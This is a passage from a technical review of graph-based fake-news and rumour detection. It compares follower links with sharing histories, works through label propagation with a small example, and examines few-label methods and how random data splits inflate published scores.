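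|---|---|---|---|
| Original limit (30% of a class) | 94.7 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| More than 10% of a class | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| More than 5% | 77.2 | 76.9 | 77.1 |
| More than 1% | 65.9 | 69.1 | 72.0 |

A hyperbolic GCN places the nodes in a curved space that suits tree-like networks. Under the strictest limit, all seven graph models had F1 scores between 65 and 72. RoBERTa gets 68.6 without any graph, so the network added almost nothing there and sometimes made the result worse.

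The limits are high in absolute terms. On GossipCop, 10% of a class is about 470 false articles or 1,570 true ones, and 1% is about 47 or 157. Few people share 1,570 celebrity stories by hand, so the accounts removed first were probably automated feeds, fan pages or outlets. Most of the signal on GossipCop seems to have come from accounts like these. This is consistent with earlier studies, which found that a few accounts do most of the sharing of false stories. But the detector would lose most of its advantage if the platform suspended those accounts or their owners opened new ones.

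This test did not isolate the effect of memorisation, because removing a user also removes their links and leaves others with fewer neighbours. Under the strictest limit, the graph kept only 65% of its original density. Even so, the remaining follow links did not make up for the missing histories.

### Does the graph without text contain text?

The R-GCN that Chandra and colleagues call a "social baseline" still had access to words from articles through its user nodes, although they describe it as having no access to text. They changed only how the article nodes started, giving them random numbers instead of words. They say they constructed the user nodes as before, and a user's starting list records the words in every article the user shared.

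If the model starts with a list of words from the articles each user shared, its score of 89.7 on GossipCop doesn't come from the follower network alone. A list containing "divorce", "pregnant" and "feud" reveals a lot about the kind of story the user likes. The lists might even include words from test articles, because the description refers to all the articles a user shared, not only those in the training set. A user whose only shared article was in the test set would then start with a copy of that article's vocabulary.

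The sentence could also mean that the researchers made the user lists by combining the random article numbers. In that case the lists would contain nothing from the articles' text, but two users who had shared the same articles would still start with similar lists. On either reading, the baseline uses sharing histories as well as follow links, so its 12.5-point lead over the vote can't be credited to the follower network alone.

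The comparison between the R-GCN and the ordinary GCN also doesn't show whether follow links are useful. Using the R-GCN, which has separate weights for the two kinds of link, raised SAFER's F1 on GossipCop from 93.6 to 94.7. The gain could come from useful follow links, or from the model learning to ignore useless ones without ignoring shares. The obvious test is to retrain the model with only the sharing links. Chandra and colleagues published their code but did not report this test.

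### What follow links add to a sharing history

The most direct test comes from *Graph Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Fake News Detection* (Han, Karunasekera and Leckie, 2020), which classified cascades using the repost graph and simple profile details, such as the number of followers, but no text. Adding links for who followed whom made no significant difference, perhaps because the graphs already connected people through reposts.

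*Identifying Fake News from Twitter Sharing Data* (2019) classified news items with about 90% accuracy using only a graph of users and the items they shared, with no follow links. Its "harmonic" algorithm gives each user a score of (α − β) / (α + β), where α is one more than the number of reliable items they have shared and β is one more than the number of fake items. Someone with three reliable items and one fake one has α = 4 and β = 2, so they score 0.33. Someone who has shared a single fake item scores −0.33, whereas the credibility score of Monti and colleagues would give that person −1. Adding one to each count keeps the algorithm from giving too much weight to short records. The algorithm then uses the users' scores to update the scores of the items they shared, uses those to update the users' scores, and repeats until the scores settle.

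The 90% result has the same weakness as the GossipCop result. Each article took its label from its website, so when a user regularly shares articles from one unreliable site, their sharing reveals the label of that site's next article. The researchers knew about this problem and left out links between articles and their websites, although including them would have raised accuracy above 95%. But a site's regular readers still provide much of the same information indirectly.

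*Nothing Stands Alone* (2022) also doesn't use follow links. It puts articles in groups, for example all the articles that one person shared, and passes information among the articles in each group. Other groups connect articles by time or by the people and places they mention. On both PolitiFact and GossipCop, the user-based groups contributed most to the result, whichever other groups the researchers combined them with.

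In *True or False?*, Rode-Hasinger, Kruspe and Zhu (2022) classified single tweets from the PolitiFact data, using a graph that linked users only to the tweets they had posted or retweeted. Their best model had an F1 of 0.947, against 0.862 for a classifier that used the same text without the graph. F1 was still 0.910 when they replaced the information about users with random numbers, so a good part of the gain came from the links themselves, which connect tweets that have a user in common. Replacing the tweets' text with random numbers cut F1 to 0.659, so the text mattered far more than the information about users.

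Their test was easier than it looks because they divided the 98,000 tweets at random. The PolitiFact data contains only about 900 articles, so tweets about the same article ended up in both the training and test sets. They removed exact duplicates, but a model could still recognise a story from the training set. On a smaller set of Covid-19 tweets in several languages, the best graph model had an F1 of 0.487, against 0.414 for the best model without a graph. Randomising either the text or the user information reduced the graph model's F1 to about 0.30.

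These results and the earlier evidence suggest that follow links add little once a detector knows what most of the sharers have shared before. Zhou and Zafarani's classifier lost 13 points without sharing histories, and UNES, which had only follow links, got 37 of 48 articles right. Follow links contain information, but much of it probably overlaps with the sharing histories, since people who follow each other tend to share similar things.

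Follow links and sharing histories should overlap least for people who have no history, but SAFER was poorly suited to testing this. Chandra and colleagues kept only the most active users, up to 30,000 on GossipCop, because users who had shared only one or two articles gave the graph model too little to learn from. This left the people who least need follow links. In Su and colleagues' data, more than four fifths of the accounts had tweeted only one of the articles. For such people, the records of the accounts they follow might be the only evidence. A fair experiment would score the same detector with histories, with follow links and with both, and report the results separately for users with long and short records.

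### Graph models against simpler ones since 2025

Karn and Jensen compared graph models with a plain neural network that ignored every link. Their links were reposts and replies, so the comparison did not directly test follower links. Only one graph model, based on Monti and colleagues' design, clearly beat the plain network on GossipCop, scoring 96.1% against 90.8%. On PolitiFact it scored 82.7% against 74.3%.

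Even this lead may have little to do with the graph. The model joins the output of its graph layers to a separate summary of the text, which the plain network didn't do. Karn and Jensen also give two sets of figures for the plain network, and the set in their discussion, 93.9% on GossipCop and 80.9% on PolitiFact, would cut the lead to about two points on each. PolitiFact has only 314 stories, and its confidence intervals extend 4 to 11 points either way.

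Karn and Jensen also reassigned the nodes' details at random across all the stories, which should leave only the structure to learn from. Two graph models still scored about 80% on GossipCop, while two others did no better than guessing. Karn and Jensen suspect that the successful pair used the size or density of the graphs, since false and true stories differed in how many people had shared them. The tree contained little other useful information, because more than 75% of the nodes were one link from the original post. On artificial data in which the structure was informative and the details were unreliable, graph models beat the plain network by as much as 20 points.

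Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection*, report the opposite result, with graph models ahead of simpler ones on all seven of their datasets. The links in their graphs connect articles with similar wording, so this result is not evidence about social networks. The size of the lead is also doubtful. On *FakeNewsNet*, the best graph model had an F1 of 79.1 and the plain neural network 66.4, but the plain network's score varied by 28.8 points between runs. On six of the seven datasets, the spread of every simple model's scores is between 42% and 44% of its average, which is what we would see if about one run in six had been counted as zero by mistake. Without those runs, the plain network would score about 79 on *FakeNewsNet*, level with the graph model, though graph models would still lead clearly on the two largest datasets.

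### Rating outlets by the company they keep

The best recent evidence for network data comes from rating news outlets themselves, which avoids confusing the reliability of an outlet with that of its articles. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) studied 6,106 news websites that people had linked to in 24,658 English-language Telegram chats. They connected two websites if the same chats shared both more often than chance would predict, given each site's popularity and each chat's activity. Connected websites tended to have similar reliability scores. The correlation was a modest 0.22, but none of 5,000 random reshufflings of the scores matched it.

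The researchers then sorted the websites into unreliable, questionable and reliable, using scores that combine six existing sets of ratings. Given the text of each site's articles, a GraphSAGE model classified 63% of the sites correctly and a plain neural network 55%. Given only measures of how links spread, such as how many chats shared them and how sudden the bursts of sharing were, GraphSAGE got 53% right and the plain network 47%.

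The paper compares these figures with 36% for random guessing, but 549 of the 1,222 test websites were questionable, so always answering "questionable" would get 45%. The plain network without text did barely better than that. Averaging the scores of a site's neighbours, the simplest way of using the network, got only 38%. GraphSAGE correctly identified 42 of the 171 unreliable sites without text and 101 with it.

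The margin of error on each accuracy is under 3 points, so GraphSAGE's lead of 8 points is probably real. On validation loss, which also takes a model's confidence into account, the two models with text were almost level, at 0.83 for GraphSAGE and 0.85 for the plain network. The links in this study come from what groups share, and Telegram chats have no follower network like Twitter's, so this is another result that relies on sharing records rather than follower links.

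### Language models that can search

SAFER's text model learned from labelled articles and couldn't look anything up. The current alternative to a network detector is a large language model that can search the web, and it makes different mistakes.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate about 6,100 claims on PolitiFact's six-level scale. Ordinary models without search had macro F1 scores between about 0.1 and 0.3, far lower than the scores above, partly because the task has six answers instead of two. Web search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a source. The best score rose to 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own fact-checks.

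The supplied summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the right one was among the first three results for 96% of claims, so the models in effect had to find the answer and copy it. Web search sometimes let them do the same. The two GPT models linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim in 44% and 46% of their answers. DeVerna and colleagues did not test the models on breaking news, when no fact-check exists yet. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

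More recent results still show lower accuracy when a system has to find its own evidence. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) reports that language-model agents are between 54.2% and 72.8% accurate when they retrieve their own evidence, and above 81.6% when they receive evidence that people have selected. These figures come from several test sets of claims, so we can't rank them against SAFER's F1 on articles. A useful comparison would test both kinds of detector on the same new stories on the day they appear.

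People already use language models this way. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to verify. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Community Notes, X's system for user-written corrections, had no note of any kind on 84.4% of the posts. When X displayed a note, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

Network detectors have to wait for people to share a story before they can judge it. Monti and colleagues' model needed about two hours of sharing to reach an AUC above 90%. Grok can answer quickly, but only when someone asks, and its answer can be wrong. A network detector could monitor every story as it spreads and send the suspicious ones to a language model or a human fact-checker. It could make some mistakes, as long as the stories it flagged were false much more often than average.

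## Learning from few labelled stories

The detectors in the last two sections learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled stories, which are scarce because people have to judge each one. Labels also become less useful as they age. Cui and Jia (2025), in *Graph Representation Learning with Massive Unlabeled Data for Rumor Detection*, point out that platforms often delete rumours soon after detecting them, and that the common benchmarks are many years old while new rumours tend to concern the latest events.

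Sharers and their connections are much easier to collect than labelled stories. The 1,054 labelled articles used for FANG came with 54,461 users, who averaged 58 follow links each. Semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled accounts can help only by showing which people and stories belong together. Zhu (2007), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey*, warns that unlabelled data can make a classifier worse when the method's assumptions don't fit the problem. For follower networks, the assumption is that people who follow each other share stories of similar reliability.

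### Two labels and four unknown scores

Label propagation is the simplest method of this kind. Suppose fact-checkers have judged story X false, which gives it a score of 1, and story Y true, which gives it a score of 0. User 1 shared X and user 3 shared Y. User 2 shared neither, but has follow links with users 1 and 3. Then users 1 and 2 share a new story, Z.

The two judged stories keep their scores, and every other node takes the average of its neighbours' scores. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, write the rule for an unlabelled node j as:

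f(j) = (1 / d_j) × Σ w_ij × f(i)

The sum runs over j's neighbours i, w_ij is the weight of the link between i and j, and d_j is the total weight of j's links. All weights are 1 in this example. We can start every unknown score at 0.5 and apply the rule repeatedly until nothing changes:

| Node | Neighbours | Start | One round | Two rounds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | X, user 2, Z | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
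| User 2 | User 1, user 3, Z | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
| User 3 | Y, user 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| Z | User 1, user 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 7/11 = 0.64 |

The final scores don't depend on the starting values, and they can be understood as the chances of reaching one judged story before another by following links at random. Starting from Z, we reach X before Y with probability 7/11.

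Before Z appeared, only the follow links connected user 2 to a judged story, and they gave user 2 a score of exactly 0.5. With Z in the network, user 2 would get a score even without the follow links, because Z connects user 2 to user 1 and so to X. But nothing would then connect Z or either user to Y, so all three would score 1. That is far too confident when the only evidence is one false story that one of the sharers posted. The follow links add the evidence from Y and lower Z's score to 0.64.

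The simplest rule is to call a story false if its score is above 0.5. Zhu and colleagues found that this works when the classes are well separated but otherwise tends to put far too many nodes in one class. They advise against "fully" trusting the graph and instead rescale the scores to match the known proportion of each class. Z has 7/24 of the total score for falsehood among the four unlabelled nodes and 4/20 of the total for truth. If 17% of stories are false, as in the data of Monti and colleagues, multiplying these shares by 0.17 and 0.83 gives 0.05 and 0.17, so Z now counts as true. Four nodes are too few to use this method seriously, but the example shows that the label of a borderline story can depend on the assumed proportion as much as on the network.

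Zhu and colleagues also show how to add another classifier's prediction by attaching an extra node that holds it. If a text model scores Z at 0.2 and that score gets half the weight in Z's average, Z's score drops from 0.64 to 0.33.

### Stories that arrive after training

Label propagation is transductive, meaning it only scores nodes that are in the graph when it runs. An inductive method learns a rule that also works on nodes that were absent during training. Zhu's survey compares transductive learning to a take-home exam and inductive learning to an in-class exam.

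The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, at least for label propagation. Before Z appeared, users 1 and 2 had scores of 0.75 and 0.5. Keeping those scores fixed and averaging them gives Z a score of 0.625, close to the 0.636 from rerunning the whole calculation. A monitoring system could score each new story this way and update the users' scores overnight.

The difference matters more for judging experiments. If a researcher puts a whole dataset in one graph, the model can use the verdict on a June story to classify a March story shared by the same person, which no real detector could have done in March. SAFER avoided part of this problem by leaving the test articles out of its graph.

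Nguyen and colleagues chose GraphSAGE for FANG because it is inductive, so FANG can process a new user or article without retraining.

### How FANG works

FANG, short for Factual News Graph, has three kinds of nodes: articles, the outlets that published them and users. Each node starts with numbers that describe some text. For an article this is its body, for an outlet its homepage and "About us" page, and for a user their profile description. Four kinds of links connect the nodes:

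| Link | What it connects | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | Two users, if either follows the other | 58.3 per user |
| Citation | Two outlets, if one's homepage links to the other | 8.4 per outlet |
| Publication | An outlet and its article | 2.4 per outlet |
| Stance | A user and an article they posted about | 71.9 per article |

A stance is the attitude of a post towards the article. Posts that only repeat the headline count as "report" and make up about half of the total. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa text model to classify the rest as "support" or "deny", and used a second model, trained on Yelp reviews, to divide support into neutral and negative. Support can be negative because someone can pass on a false story as true while being furious about it. Questions and jokes also have to go into one of these categories, so some of the stances must be wrong. The support-or-deny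 model was right on 89% of test pairs.

To judge an article, FANG first uses GraphSAGE to represent every user, outlet and article as a list of numbers. A recurrent network, a type of model for sequences, then processes the posts about the article in the order they appeared. For each post, the network receives its author's list, the time since the article was published and the post's stance. An attention step weights the posts and combines them into one list. FANG adds this to the article's list, appends the outlet's list and passes the result to a final layer that estimates whether the article is true.

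Training minimises the sum of three losses with equal weights. The proximity loss makes nearby nodes similar:

L_prox = −Σ_r [ Σ_p ln σ(z_r · z_p) + Q × Σ_n ln σ(−z_r · z_n) ]

Here p runs over nodes that a random walk from node r reaches, n runs over nodes picked to be far from r, and Q sets how much the distant nodes count. As before, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This loss is almost the same as the one GraphSAGE uses to train without labels. FANG calculates it separately for the users and for the outlets with their articles, so follow links affect the users' lists and citations affect the outlets' lists.

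The stance loss trains the lists to predict each user's attitude to each article they posted about:

L_stance = −Σ_(u,a) Σ_c y(u,a,c) × ln f(u,a,c)

For user u, article a and stance c, y is 1 if the user took that stance and 0 otherwise. FANG calculates f by transforming the two lists with learned weights for each stance, multiplying them together, and turning the four results into probabilities. Suppose the results for Maya and the pie story are 1 for neutral support, 0 for negative support, 2 for denial and 0 for a plain report. Raising e to the power of each result and dividing by the total gives denial a probability of 61%. If Maya did deny the story, the loss is 0.49. If she only repeated the headline, the loss is 2.49, and training adjusts the lists to improve the prediction.

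The fake-news loss is the only one that uses fact-checkers' verdicts:

L_news = −(1/T) × Σ_a [ y_a × ln σ(o_a) + (1 − y_a) × ln(1 − σ(o_a)) ]

T is the number of articles in a training batch, o_a is the final layer's output for article a, and y_a is 1 for a true article and 0 for a false one. If σ(o_a) is 0.8, the article adds 0.22 to the sum when it is true and 1.61 when it is false. (The published version of this formula has no minus sign, and the published proximity loss has one only on its first term. Taken literally, they would reward wrong answers and make unconnected nodes similar, so these are surely misprints.)

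This design should help most when verdicts are scarce. The dataset has about 75,800 stances, one for each post, but only 1,054 verdicts.

### FANG with a tenth of the data

Nguyen and colleagues trained FANG and two other models, a GCN and CSI, on varying fractions of the articles. The GCN used the same kinds of links as FANG. CSI, an older model, combines the article's text and the timing of posts with information about which users share the same stories. The last column gives the scores for FANG without the stance loss. All scores are AUCs.

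| Share of articles used for training | CSI | GCN | FANG | FANG without the stance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.636 | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.640 |
| 30% | 0.671 | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.671 |
| 50% | 0.670 | 0.680 | 0.717 | 0.677 |
| 70% | 0.689 | 0.664 | 0.723 | 0.709 |
| 90% | 0.691 | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.741 |

FANG scored highest at every training-set size, which is the best evidence for it. But the claim that it is especially robust to scarce labels holds only against the GCN. When the training data shrank from 90% to 10%, FANG's score fell by 0.084, the GCN's by 0.115 and CSI's by 0.055. FANG's lead over CSI therefore halved when labels were scarcest, which is when the extra structure should have helped most.

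Removing the stance loss lowered FANG's score by 0.029 to 0.039 with up to half of the data, but by only 0.011 with 90%, as we would expect if the stances make up for missing verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues put the largest relative loss at 6.39%, with 30% of the data, but their table gives 4.7% there and a peak of 5.5% at 50%. Without the stance loss, FANG did no better than CSI with 10% or 30% of the data, although it still had the follow links, the citations and the proximity loss. Its advantage when labels were scarce therefore seems to have come from what users wrote about the stories. Nguyen and colleagues did not test FANG without the follow links, so the contribution of those links remains unknown.

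All these differences are small for the amount of test data. FANG's AUC of 0.752 matches the figure Su and colleagues report for it, and their results imply about 48 test articles. With so few articles, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07. Comparisons between models on the same articles are more precise, but a gap of 0.03 could still be due to chance.

FANG needed a lot of human work beyond labelling 10% of the dataset, which is about 105 articles. Researchers usually need more verdicts to choose a model's settings and to decide when to stop training. A validation set of 5%, the size Su and colleagues used, would add 53 articles, bringing the total to about 158. The stance model was also trained on its own data, 2,527 labelled pairs of texts about 31 news events. However, judging whether a post supports a headline is much easier than judging whether the headline is true, and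 the stance model can be reused.

In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the vectors FANG learns for articles separate true articles from false ones. After training on 30% of the data, they clustered the articles by their vectors and measured homogeneity, which is 1 if every cluster contains only true or only false articles. FANG scored 0.051 and the GCN 0.0006. FANG's score is much higher, but its clusters still barely distinguish true articles from false ones.

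### Rules in place of verdicts

A detector can also learn from general rules about who shares what, instead of predicting stances. Shu and colleagues call this weak social supervision. A rule can produce a rough label for each unlabelled story, such as "false" if most of its sharers have untrustworthy profiles, or it can act as a constraint that penalises a model when its numerical representations break the rule. Constraints avoid training on thousands of wrong labels, but their usefulness still depends on how accurate the rule is.

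Their main example, TriFN, uses three constraints. Users connected in the social network should have similar tastes in news. An article's list of numbers should help predict its outlet's political bias, because strongly partisan outlets are assumed to publish more false stories. A false story's list should be close to the lists of users with low credibility. TriFN uses matrix factorisation to find the lists that best satisfy these constraints, approximating a large table of connections with the product of smaller tables.

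On 240 PolitiFact stories, TriFN's accuracy reached 87%, and it was already about 75% with only the first 12 hours of sharing. Shu and colleagues varied the hours of sharing and not the number of verdicts, though they describe this as a test with different amounts of weak supervision. The result is therefore evidence about early detection and doesn't show how TriFN would do with 20 labelled stories. TriFN also needs ratings of outlets' bias, so the number of fact-checked stories understates the labelled data it requires.

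Some methods need only false stories as labelled examples. This suits fact-checking, where true stories can be hard to find. A positive-unlabelled method starts with a few known false stories and many unlabelled ones, and treats the unlabelled stories least like the known false ones as true. One-class methods train on false stories only, and many of them learn what those look like and reject everything else.

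*LOSS-GAT* (Lakzaei, Chehreghani and Bagheri, 2024) combines the two ideas. It connects each article to the articles with the most similar text, then uses the Katz index to score how close each one is to the known false stories. The index counts all the paths between two nodes but gives longer paths less weight. If the weight per step is 0.1, a direct link adds 0.1 and every two-step path adds 0.01. The closest articles get a provisional "false" label and the most distant a provisional "true" one. A graph attention network then learns from these labels and relabels every article, and a second network learns from a random part of the first network's labels.

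Lakzaei and colleagues report a gain of more than 10% over earlier methods. They also report better results than a decision tree and a random forest that had labelled examples of both real and fake news, but these are weak baselines for a neural network. The method uses no information about users. Its graph also depends on the assumption that articles with similar text are equally reliable, which fails for a false story and an article debunking it, since the two use mostly the same words.

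### Sixteen labelled stories

*Prompt-and-Align* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used as few as 16 labelled stories, half of them false. Its method has a text stage and a network stage. The text stage puts a blank in front of each article and trains BERT to fill it with "news" or "rumor". BERT has already learned how people use those words, so it needs fewer examples than a model that has to learn two meaningless categories.

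The network stage links two stories if the same people reposted both. Wu and colleagues kept only users with at least five reposts. Each user adds to the link's weight the number of times they reposted one story multiplied by the number of times they reposted the other. Someone who reposted both stories ten times adds 100, as much as a hundred people who reposted each of them once, so a few accounts that repost the same stories many times can have a large effect even after the method rescales the links. The method then starts from the text model's predictions, replaces those for labelled stories with their verdicts, and rounds the most confident 5% of the rest to a definite answer. Finally, it averages the scores over the graph twice, which is label propagation stopped early.

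In one example, the text model gave a false report of Donald Trump's death a 0.6 probability of being real. The report's strongest link was to a story labelled false, and one round of averaging corrected the mistake.

The next table shows accuracy in per cent on test sets where guessing gets about 50%. "Best rival" is the strongest of ten other methods in each case.

| Data | Labels | Wu and colleagues | Best rival | FANG, reduced |
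|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 16 | 85.3 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| PolitiFact | 128 | 89.5 | 84.5 | 77.6 |
| GossipCop | 16 | 61.2 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| GossipCop | 128 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| Part of FANG's own dataset | 16 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| Part of FANG's own dataset | 128 | 64.4 | 61.9 | 60.5 |

The last column is not a fair test of FANG. To give every method the same information, Wu and colleagues kept only the parts of FANG that handle the article's text, who shared it and who the users are. They left out the follow links and the stances, and the stances helped most in FANG's own experiments with few labels.

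The score of 85.3 with 16 labels depends a good deal on the wording around the blank. Wu and colleagues tried two other phrasings on PolitiFact and got 73.6 and 78.6. With 128 labels, the three phrasings scored within a point of each other. The paper describes only training and test sets, and without a validation set, someone with 16 labelled stories would have had no way to know which phrasing to choose. Still, even the worst of the three beat the best competing method by five points, and every figure is an average of 20 runs.

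The method gained least on FANG's articles, where even 128 labels gave only 64.4%. One likely reason is that few users there shared enough stories to connect them. The dataset has 50,549 reposts and other engagements by 37,165 users. If that total counts every repost, at most 9% of the users can have had five or more, and the others have no effect on the graph. Follow links might be useful for those other users, but nobody seems to have tried adding them to this method.

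### Unlabelled rumours by the hundred thousand

Most newer work with few labels builds its graph from replies or reposts rather than follow links. Cui and Jia collected about 210,000 unlabelled topics from Weibo and 205,000 from Twitter, mostly ordinary discussions from 2022 and 2023, each with its tree of replies. They trained a graph neural network on these trees before training it on labelled rumours. In one version of the first stage, they hid the numbers representing half the posts in a tree and trained the network to reconstruct them from the rest. In another, called InfoGraph, the network learned to match each post with its own tree rather than another.

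With 10 labelled examples from Weibo, InfoGraph reached an accuracy of 80.8% on a dataset where about half the claims are rumours. With the full labelled set, which has 4,664 claims in all, its accuracy was between 94.8% and 95.3%, depending on how they combined the two kinds of training. The gain from the unlabelled data itself was modest when labels were plentiful:

| What the InfoGraph network trained on | Weibo | Weibo rumours from 2012–2022 |
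|---|---|---|
| Labelled claims only | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| The same claims, with the label-free task added | 93.9% | 87.2% |
| Unlabelled topics as well | 95.3% | 88.6% |

Cui and Jia say that these general methods beat models designed for rumours, but their table includes an exception in RAGCL, their own earlier rumour model, which scored 95.9% on Weibo and nearly matched the best new result on the second dataset. Their network also uses the text of posts and replies, and the average claim in the labelled Weibo data has 804 posts, so the 80.8% result applies to rumours that have already caused a lot of discussion.

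Label propagation is still in use. *Synergizing LLMs with Global Label Propagation for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2025) combines it with large language models, which can now do what BERT did in Wu and colleagues' method.

The methods in this section differ most in what their links connect, and only two of them use follow links:

| Method | Human labels it needs | What its links connect | Follow links |
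|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues (FANG) | Verdicts of both kinds, stance pairs | Users, outlets and articles | Yes |
| Shu and colleagues (TriFN) | Verdicts of both kinds, ratings of outlets' bias | Users, outlets and articles | Yes |
| Lakzaei and colleagues (LOSS-GAT) | False stories only | Articles with similar text | No |
| Wu and colleagues | 16 to 128 verdicts | Stories that the same people reposted | No |
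| Cui and Jia | 10 verdicts or more | Posts and replies | No |

### Do connected users share alike?

Unlabelled accounts help only to the extent that connected people share similar stories, and links between people who don't can make the results worse. Suppose the small network also had a follow link between user 1, who shared the false story, and user 3, who shared the true one. They might be political opponents who keep an eye on each other. User 1's score would fall from 0.73 to 0.62, user 3's would rise from 0.27 to 0.38, and Z would move from 0.64 to 0.57. With enough links like this, every score would drift towards 0.5. The study of Telegram chats in the last section found a similar problem with news sites, where averaging the neighbours' reliability scores did worse than giving every site the same answer.

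Wu and colleagues found some evidence that individual users consistently engage with either fake or true stories. For most users with at least five engagements, the proportion that involved fake stories was close to 0 or 1. This supports connecting stories through the people who share them, but it doesn't show that two people who follow each other have the same habits, which FANG and TriFN rely on. On GossipCop, the consistency may also reflect loyalty to one website, since all the true stories there came from E! Online.

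Users' habits may also change over time. *Chasing Label Shifters* (2026) follows 6,091 GossipCop users through 37 weeks in 2017 and 2018 and labels each one weekly by whether more than half of the articles they engaged with that week were fabricated. It treats predicting these changing labels as a separate problem. Some of the changes must be noise, because the label of a person who shares one article a week depends on that article alone. But if others are real, label propagation mixes old habits with new ones, because it gives each user a single score for the whole period.

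To test how much the follow links contribute when labels are scarce, one could train FANG on 105 articles, first with the real links and then with the links shuffled at random so that every user keeps the same number. If the AUC stays near 0.67 after shuffling, the links were not helping.

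## New users, new topics and the first hours of a story

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from random splits, in which researchers shuffle the labelled stories, train on most of them and test on the rest. A detector in real use has to judge stories about events that aren't in its training data, often shared by accounts that aren't there either, and it should do so before the stories spread widely.

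### The same event in training and test

Twitter15 is a benchmark of 1,490 tweets labelled as true rumours, false rumours, unverified rumours or ordinary news. Eighty of them report the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 are labelled "true", and 78 contain Walker's name. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, use this example to explain how random splits inflate scores. Their random split puts 67.5% of tweets in the training set and 22.5% in the test set, so we would expect about 54 of the 80 in training and 18 in the test. A model that learns only to associate "Paul Walker" with "true" will get nearly all 18 right, but that association won't help it detect a hoax about another celebrity's death.

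The problem comes from how researchers collected the tweets. They searched for the keywords of a fact-checked claim and gave every tweet they found the same label. Over 70% of Twitter15, and of a similar benchmark, Twitter16, consists of events with more than five tweets that share keywords. If a test tweet belongs to an event with six tweets, and each of the other five has a 32.5% chance of being outside the training set, the chance that at least one is in it is 1 − 0.325⁵, or 99.6%. The method also produces wrong labels. One tweet in Twitter15 links to an authentic Reuters photo of the MH17 plane crash but is labeled "false" because it shares keywords with a claim about a fabricated photo.

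A detector that ignores the text can still have this problem. Twitter16 combines several older collections, one of which supplied only true rumours. The tweets in that collection spread quickly and drew few interactions. A detector that uses only the pattern of spread could learn to recognise the collection and appear to have learned how true rumours spread.

Wu and Hooi removed the overlap by putting all the tweets about an event in either the training set or the test set. They tested eight models, four that use how a post spreads and four that use only text. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, split by date instead, training on the oldest 70% of posts and testing on the newest 20%. The table includes two of their models: Bi-GCN, a graph network that follows the tree of comments in both directions,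 and H-Trans, a text model that processes a post together with its comments.

| Stricter split | Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, stricter split | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By event (Wu and Hooi) | Twitter15 | Range of eight | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% | About 25% |
| By event (Wu and Hooi) | Twitter16 | Range of eight | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% | About 25% |
| By event (Wu and Hooi) | PHEME | Range of eight | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% | About 25% |
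| By date (Mu and colleagues) | Twitter15 | Bi-GCN | 83.8% | 41.5% | 24.0% |
| By date (Mu and colleagues) | Weibo, older set | Bi-GCN | 89.2% | 84.3% | 49.3% |
| By date (Mu and colleagues) | Weibo, newer set | H-Trans | 95.9% | 85.0% | 50.1% |

*Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) reports a similar gap on PHEME for another model, whose F-score was 77.4 with a random split and 37.5 points lower with a split by event.

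Most of the inflation from random splits seems to come from the wording of the original post. When Mu and colleagues removed that text, the random split no longer gave consistently better scores. A classifier that used only the profile of the person who posted the rumour scored 38.3% on Twitter15 with a random split and 37.5% with a split by date. Profiles go out of date more slowly than topics, but they were not very informative on this benchmark.

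Comments alone gave 93.8% accuracy on the newest posts in the older Weibo set. Mu and colleagues found that comments on false rumours often contained words such as "false" and "really?", so some readers had already started to debunk them. This evidence isn't available when a rumour first appears.

### Leaks through a shared audience

Random splits also let a detector use verdicts from the future, as in the earlier example of the June and March stories. Reposts made after the training period can leak in the same way if the training graph includes them. In *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed both leaks from the PolitiFact and GossipCop data. They ordered the stories by publication date, trained on the first 70% and tested on the last 20%, and excluded reposts made after the training period from the training graph. The F1 scores of four existing detectors,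 including FANG and a model based on the design of Monti and colleagues, fell by up to 8.6 points compared with the usual procedure.

The more realistic test also changes how useful the social data looks. On PolitiFact, FANG's F1 was 82.6, against 81.7 for a BERT model that saw only the article. The gap in accuracy was 1.3 points, or between one and two articles in a test set of about 119. The social data still helped a great deal on GossipCop, where FANG scored 83.4 and BERT 69.1. We would expect this if a detector can recognise E! Online's regular readers.

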